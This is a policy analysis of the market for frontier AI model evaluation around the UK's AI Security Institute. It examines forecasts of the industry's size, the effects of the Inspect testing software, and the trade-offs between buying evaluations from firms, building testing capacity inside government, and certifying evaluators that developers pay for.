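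Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless credit the ecosystem around AISI with creating the 12,500 jobs, and name GovAI, Apollo Research and Faculty as examples. DSIT's count left out non-profits, so it can't have included GovAI, or Apollo, which was still a non-profit at the time. If the Contracts Finder notice is the right one, Frontier Economics finished its contract before AISI was five months old, so most of the jobs must have existed without AISI.

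The £1.01 billion is also gross value added (GVA), although ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) describes it as revenue. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts the British cybersecurity industry's revenue at £14.7 billion and its GVA at £9.1 billion. At the same ratio, AI assurance firms would have revenue of about £1.6 billion. AISI's known contracts come to roughly £14 million a year, less than 1% of that revenue, and much of this money goes to non-profits and foreign firms outside DSIT's count.

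### A forecast that almost tripled in ten months

In November 2024 DSIT estimated that the industry's GVA could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as fast as in the previous five years, which works out at 18.5% a year. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the 2035 figure to "over £18.8 billion" if Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread use of AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The roadmap doesn't explain how the government calculated the new figure, and it gives the number of assurance firms as 524 in one place and 161 in another.

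The minister responsible told MPs that the industry could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion, according to UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, but the roadmap itself gives that figure as a minimum for 2035. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the figure as nearly £20 billion by 2030. They may have confused it with the Social Market Foundation's estimate that British firms could earn £18 billion by 2030.

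An industry with a GVA of £18.8 billion would be twice the size of Britain's whole cybersecurity industry, which employs nearly 70,000 people. AI assurance now produces about £80,000 per worker, so at that rate it would need

£18.8 billion ÷ £80,000 ≈ 235,000 workers.

Automation could reduce that number a lot. Very fast growth is also possible. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports that the gross value added of the UK's AI sector doubled in a single year to £11.8 billion. But the forecast depends mainly on how many banks, hospitals and other organisations adopt AI and pay someone to check it, so AISI could double its contracts without visibly changing the total.

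### The $276 billion world market

The world figure is even less useful. Two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cited it in the Social Market Foundation's briefing. It comes from Juniper Ventures, an investment firm, which forecast that the market would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double every year, on average. Juniper has an interest in a large forecast because, according to DNV, it invests only in AI assurance. DNV is a certification company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund.

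Juniper's forecast also covers far more than evaluation. The briefing's list of "AI assurance technologies" includes content moderation, tamper-proof cases for computer chips, watermarks for AI-generated images and research on aligning AI with its developers' goals. Tests of frontier models fall mostly into one of the five categories, tools for auditing AI. Part of the forecast is a guess about inventions, because some of the technologies don't exist yet.

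Other forecasts cover narrower markets and are much smaller. The research firm Gartner (2026) covers the security of AI systems, as do the analysts Dell'Oro, whose forecast is reported in ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) covers spending on AI governance.

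| Market | Forecast | Year | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assurance technologies | $276bn | 2030 | Juniper Ventures |
| Securing AI | Almost $7.7bn | 2028 | Gartner |
| AI systems security | Nearly $8bn | 2030 | Dell'Oro |
| AI governance | Over $1bn | 2030 | Gartner |

The narrower definitions explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Dell'Oro's report suggests that businesses could spend $400 billion on AI in 2030. If Juniper's estimate is also right, the world will spend 69 cents on assurance for every dollar that businesses spend on AI.

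The British and world figures are also inconsistent. DSIT's estimate implies that UK firms alone had revenue of about $2 billion in 2024, but Juniper put the world market at $1.6 billion a year earlier, so the two must be measuring different things. The Social Market Foundation's £18 billion for Britain has the same weakness as the $276 billion world figure, because it is that figure multiplied by Britain's 8.5% share of the cybersecurity market in 2022.

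None of these estimates isolates frontier model assessment. Contracts, grants and investments involving individual evaluators are still better evidence about that market, though they are incomplete.

### How government demand could influence evaluators

Government contracts can matter a great deal to a few dozen evaluators while making up very little of a billion-pound industry. The average specialist firm in DSIT's count has a GVA of about £4.3 million, and most are smaller. AISI's known contracts average about £1 million, which would be significant for a firm of that size but not for Capgemini.

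Money also affects which risks evaluators study, probably most where AI companies buy the fewest tests. Companies already pay for plenty of cyber tests, so Irregular would have built them without AISI. They have less reason to pay for tests of harm to society, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Frontier Economics lists such "positive externalities" among the main barriers to the growth of AI assurance. The clearest case of government influence is the manipulation testing at FAR.AI and Apart Research, which donors funded because the AI Office needed it. For most other subjects, it is only plausible that government demand changed an evaluator's plans.

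A government contract may also impress other customers. Suppliers seem to think so, since FAR.AI, Capgemini and Technopolis all announced their contracts, but there is little evidence that they are right. One test would be to compare the winner of a close competition with the runner-up. If the runner-up for Rethink Priorities' £5 million contract attracts just as much new business over the next two years, the contract probably did little to improve Rethink's reputation. Outsiders can't make this comparison because DSIT didn't name the losing bidders.

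The effect may depend on the customer. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public used shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks to judge whether to trust a technology. A bank with no AI experts might do the same when it chooses an evaluator. OpenAI can judge an evaluator's work itself, so it has less need of AISI's opinion.

Governments also compete with their suppliers for staff. British assurance firms told DSIT that they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. AISI's 100 or so technical specialists are equivalent to less than 1% of the industry's workforce, but they are probably a large share of the people in Britain who can test a frontier model. AISI's salaries are low by AI company standards but may attract people from non-profits, so AISI could be drawing staff away from the organisations it wants to buy from. Some of its staff will later move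 to those organisations and take their experience with them. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Inspect: does free software help or hurt suppliers?

Inspect, AISI's free, open-source software for running evaluations, may be its most popular contribution to the market. A tester writes the tasks, and the software gives them to a model, records what the model does and scores the result. AISI has added tools for isolating AI agents during tests, for cyber evaluations and for experiments on keeping agents under control.

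Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools, and that the tools "lower the barrier to high‑quality evaluation". This is AISI's opinion of its own work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect.

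Suppose a new evaluator would need two engineers for six months to write similar software, and each costs £150,000 a year. Not having to write it would save the evaluator £150,000, as much as many of the grants that AISI's Challenge Fund advertised. The evaluator could spend that money on designing better tests.

A company that wanted to sell evaluation software could lose sales to Inspect. If ten customers would each have paid it £30,000 a year, the loss could be £300,000 a year. The company would also find it hard to compete on reputation with a government institute that tests unreleased models.

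Some evidence suggests that free tools haven't destroyed the market for paid ones. In Lot 6 of its tender, the AI Office budgeted €1.08 million for software and support for testing agents, although Inspect, a free tool, was already available. The office may want features that Inspect lacks, or a contractor that will adapt free software and fix it when it breaks. A company could sell either. Dell'Oro counts nearly 60 vendors in AI systems security, some of which sell testing tools, though probably few of them work on frontier models.

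Evaluators also don't seem to depend on selling evaluation software. Irregular, for example, gives away its SOLVE framework and earns its money from customers who want private tests and secure environments. Free software such as Inspect makes that work cheaper to deliver, so Inspect probably helps more evaluators than it hurts, except companies whose main product is evaluation software. It is unclear whether any of those companies has given up because of it.

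Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Inspect to give British firms a distinct advantage, since they could hire people trained on it and work with the team that improves it. The advantage is probably small, because American firms can download the same software at the same time and their engineers can learn it just as easily.

When testers share a tool, a single fault can also distort all their results. For example, if a fault in Inspect stops models from using a web browser properly, every tester who relies on it will underestimate what the models can do. The tool also needs constant maintenance as models change. Other organisations could take over the code if AISI lost interest or funding, but someone would have to pay engineers to maintain it.

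### Buy: governments as steady customers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan would make the government a steadier customer for British firms. Public buyers would have a predictable list of suppliers certified by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the firms could use the certificate to win private contracts.

The best argument for multi-year purchase commitments is that evaluators have large costs before their first sale. Suppose a firm needs £600,000 to build a practice network that resembles a power grid. A single order for £300,000 would leave it with a loss, so it won't build the network. If it can expect an order of that size every year for three years, it can cover the cost and offer permanent jobs to the people who build the network. AISI's early contracts were short and gave suppliers no reason to expect repeat orders.

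National control has become more attractive since the White House interrupted AISI's access to American models. A British evaluator would still need access to those models, but the US government would have less influence over its staff and tests. The UK government is already interested in buying from domestic AI companies more generally. DSIT set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* describes a consultation on buying research and development under the fund's remit.

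The Social Market Foundation would go further and create demand for products that nobody sells yet. It proposed £50 million for "pull mechanisms", which pay only for results. These include prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product if someone develops it. Its suggestions include a £10 million prize for a way to prove facts about a model, such as whether its training data contained sensitive information, without revealing the data. The foundation cites the success of a NASA competition for lunar landers, in which $2 million in prizes led to $20 million of investment.

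Prizes are probably less suitable for frontier evaluations than for lunar landers, because AI models change during the competition. A test that is hard enough for this year's models may be too easy by the time it wins. Small non-profits would also have to find the money for the work in advance. A promise to buy a set number of evaluations each year, with the details left open, would suit them better.

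The main objection to buying is that the government could depend on very few suppliers. AISI's five largest suppliers already hold 70% of the value of its known contracts, and a preference for British firms would narrow the choice further. A protected supplier could then raise its prices or fail to update its methods, and the government would have no alternative. It is also unclear which firms would count as British, since Faculty belongs to Accenture and Prolific has signed contracts through both a London company and an American one.

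AISI could reduce the risk by paying a second supplier to repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating a fifth of them would add about 20% to the cost and show whether the two suppliers' results agree. The UK's standard terms also give the government ownership of new tests, so a replacement supplier wouldn't have to rebuild them. These are good reasons to buy from several firms on multi-year contracts, but weaker reasons to require that all the firms be British, except where a test requires secrets about British infrastructure.

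### Build: testing inside government

AISI's record is the strongest evidence for assessing models in-house. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later, according to The New York Times. By comparison, DSIT took about six months just to award its openly tendered contract for chemical and biological evaluations.

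Public employees can handle secret information, work with the intelligence agencies and continue on a problem after a supplier's contract would have ended. The government can also set stricter rules on their finances than it could easily impose on a supplier. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value has since risen from roughly $4 billion to a possible $900 billion.

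The New York Times puts AISI's government backing at £360 million but doesn't state the period this covers. At the £66 million a year that AISI reports, that sum would last about five and a half years.

AISI could replace some of its contracts with staff. Leave out the studies with human participants, which need a recruiter, and its known contracts are worth about £10 million a year. If a specialist costs £200,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that would pay for

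£10 million ÷ £200,000 = 50 people.

Fifty permanent staff would be a large addition to AISI's technical team, but they couldn't cover as many subjects as 20 suppliers, and AISI may need an expert in nerve agents for only three weeks a year.

The AI Office has further to go in building in-house capacity. Most of its roughly 40 safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. But its first requests for information went to more than 30 providers, which leaves little more than one safety specialist per provider. The same staff also have to read the providers' answers and manage the tender's contractors.

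Pay is the main obstacle to hiring and keeping more people. Some AISI staff describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay. If specialists leave after two years on average and need six months to become fully productive, the institute has to replace half its team every year, and a quarter of its staff are still learning at any time. Higher salaries would help, though no government is likely to match a company that can offer shares.

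Adding capacity quickly is also a problem, even for AISI. Parliament or the Commission sets a budget a year or more ahead, and the number of models that need testing can double in that time. A supplier can move people from another customer's project within weeks. A government that tests everything itself also has no outside check on its methods. In July 2026, for example, AISI switched on internet access for a risky cyber test and had to find the mistake itself.

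Governments need some in-house expertise under any of the proposals. A government that can't run an evaluation will struggle to specify one in a contract or to notice when a supplier has done it badly. The most sensitive tests and the first tests of a new model belong in-house, because they depend on secrecy and quick access. Participant studies and large practice networks are easier to buy.

### Certify: approved evaluators, paid by developers

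Under the third proposal, AI companies would pay most of the cost. It is based on the idea of "regulatory markets", developed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Private organisations compete to provide regulatory services, and the government supervises them. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), such arrangements can range from complete self-governance to government mandates with heavy penalties.

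Certification scales much more easily than the alternatives. If the number of frontier models doubles, the companies' payments to evaluators can double too, without a new public budget. The companies can easily afford it. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its arrangement with Accenture, far more than AISI and the AI Office have committed to outside evaluations. The government would need only enough experts to examine the evaluators and withdraw certificates from bad ones.

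#### What the UK has planned

The UK's assurance roadmap is a cautious step towards certification. The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It preferred to start with individuals and judged that the market was not yet mature enough for the other two. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for UKAS to certify firms therefore goes beyond government policy. The roadmap also covers the whole assurance industry and doesn't oblige any developer to hire an evaluator.

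A consortium is to spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, defining the skills assurance professionals need and listing the information their clients should give them. A certification scheme could follow, probably beginning with AI auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. A year after the government published the roadmap, the industry still had no professional body or agreed set of competencies, according to techUK's *One year on*.

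The roadmap's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is closer to frontier work, because it is meant to fund new ways to deal with the risks of highly capable AI. It is worth less than one year of AISI's known contracts. The government planned to open the first round in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a policy database entry from July, lists the fund, but it is unclear whether the fund has paid anyone yet.

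The government has reasons to be cautious about certification. It cites research by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Certifying a bad method would make matters worse, because customers would stop questioning it. Certification can also be slow. It takes six months to a year on average under one international scheme for cybersecurity products, and a method for testing frontier models may be out of date by then. Assurance providers told the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, that they want well-defined technical standards and accreditation based on them, but many of those standards don't exist yet.

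For frontier models, it may be better to accredit firms before certifying individuals. The internet connection in Irregular's cyber tests might have gone unchecked even if every engineer involved had held a certificate. Accreditation of firms could cover what went wrong, such as isolation, live monitoring and who is responsible for each check.

Certification may also cost the public more than it appears to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current assurance efforts as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the institute expects certification schemes may need public funding or subsidies before firms take them up. A £50,000 accreditation would cost 1% of annual revenue for a firm that earns £5 million, but 10% for a non-profit that earns £500,000. Without financial help, accreditation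 could drive out the small specialists that governments most want to keep.

#### When the developer chooses its judge

The most serious objection to certification is that evaluators would depend on the companies they judge. Certification sets a minimum standard, but developers can still choose among the evaluators that meet it. Suppose one certified evaluator finds serious problems in three of every four models it tests, and another in one of every four. A developer in a hurry has a reason to choose the second. The stricter evaluator then loses business even though nobody has broken a rule, and other evaluators learn that being strict drives customers away.

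The government could prevent this by making developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Five developers might each pay £5 million a year into a common fund, and AISI or the AI Office would pick a certified evaluator for each model. No evaluator could then win work by being lenient, and the £25 million would be well above what AISI now spends on its known contracts in a year. Anthropic favours a shared pool in principle.

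Such a fund would probably need legislation in Britain, because a developer that disliked the results would stop paying into a voluntary one. It would also bring back some of the problems of the other two proposals. The government would again be the customer that evaluators have to please, and it would need enough experts of its own to know which evaluator to send.
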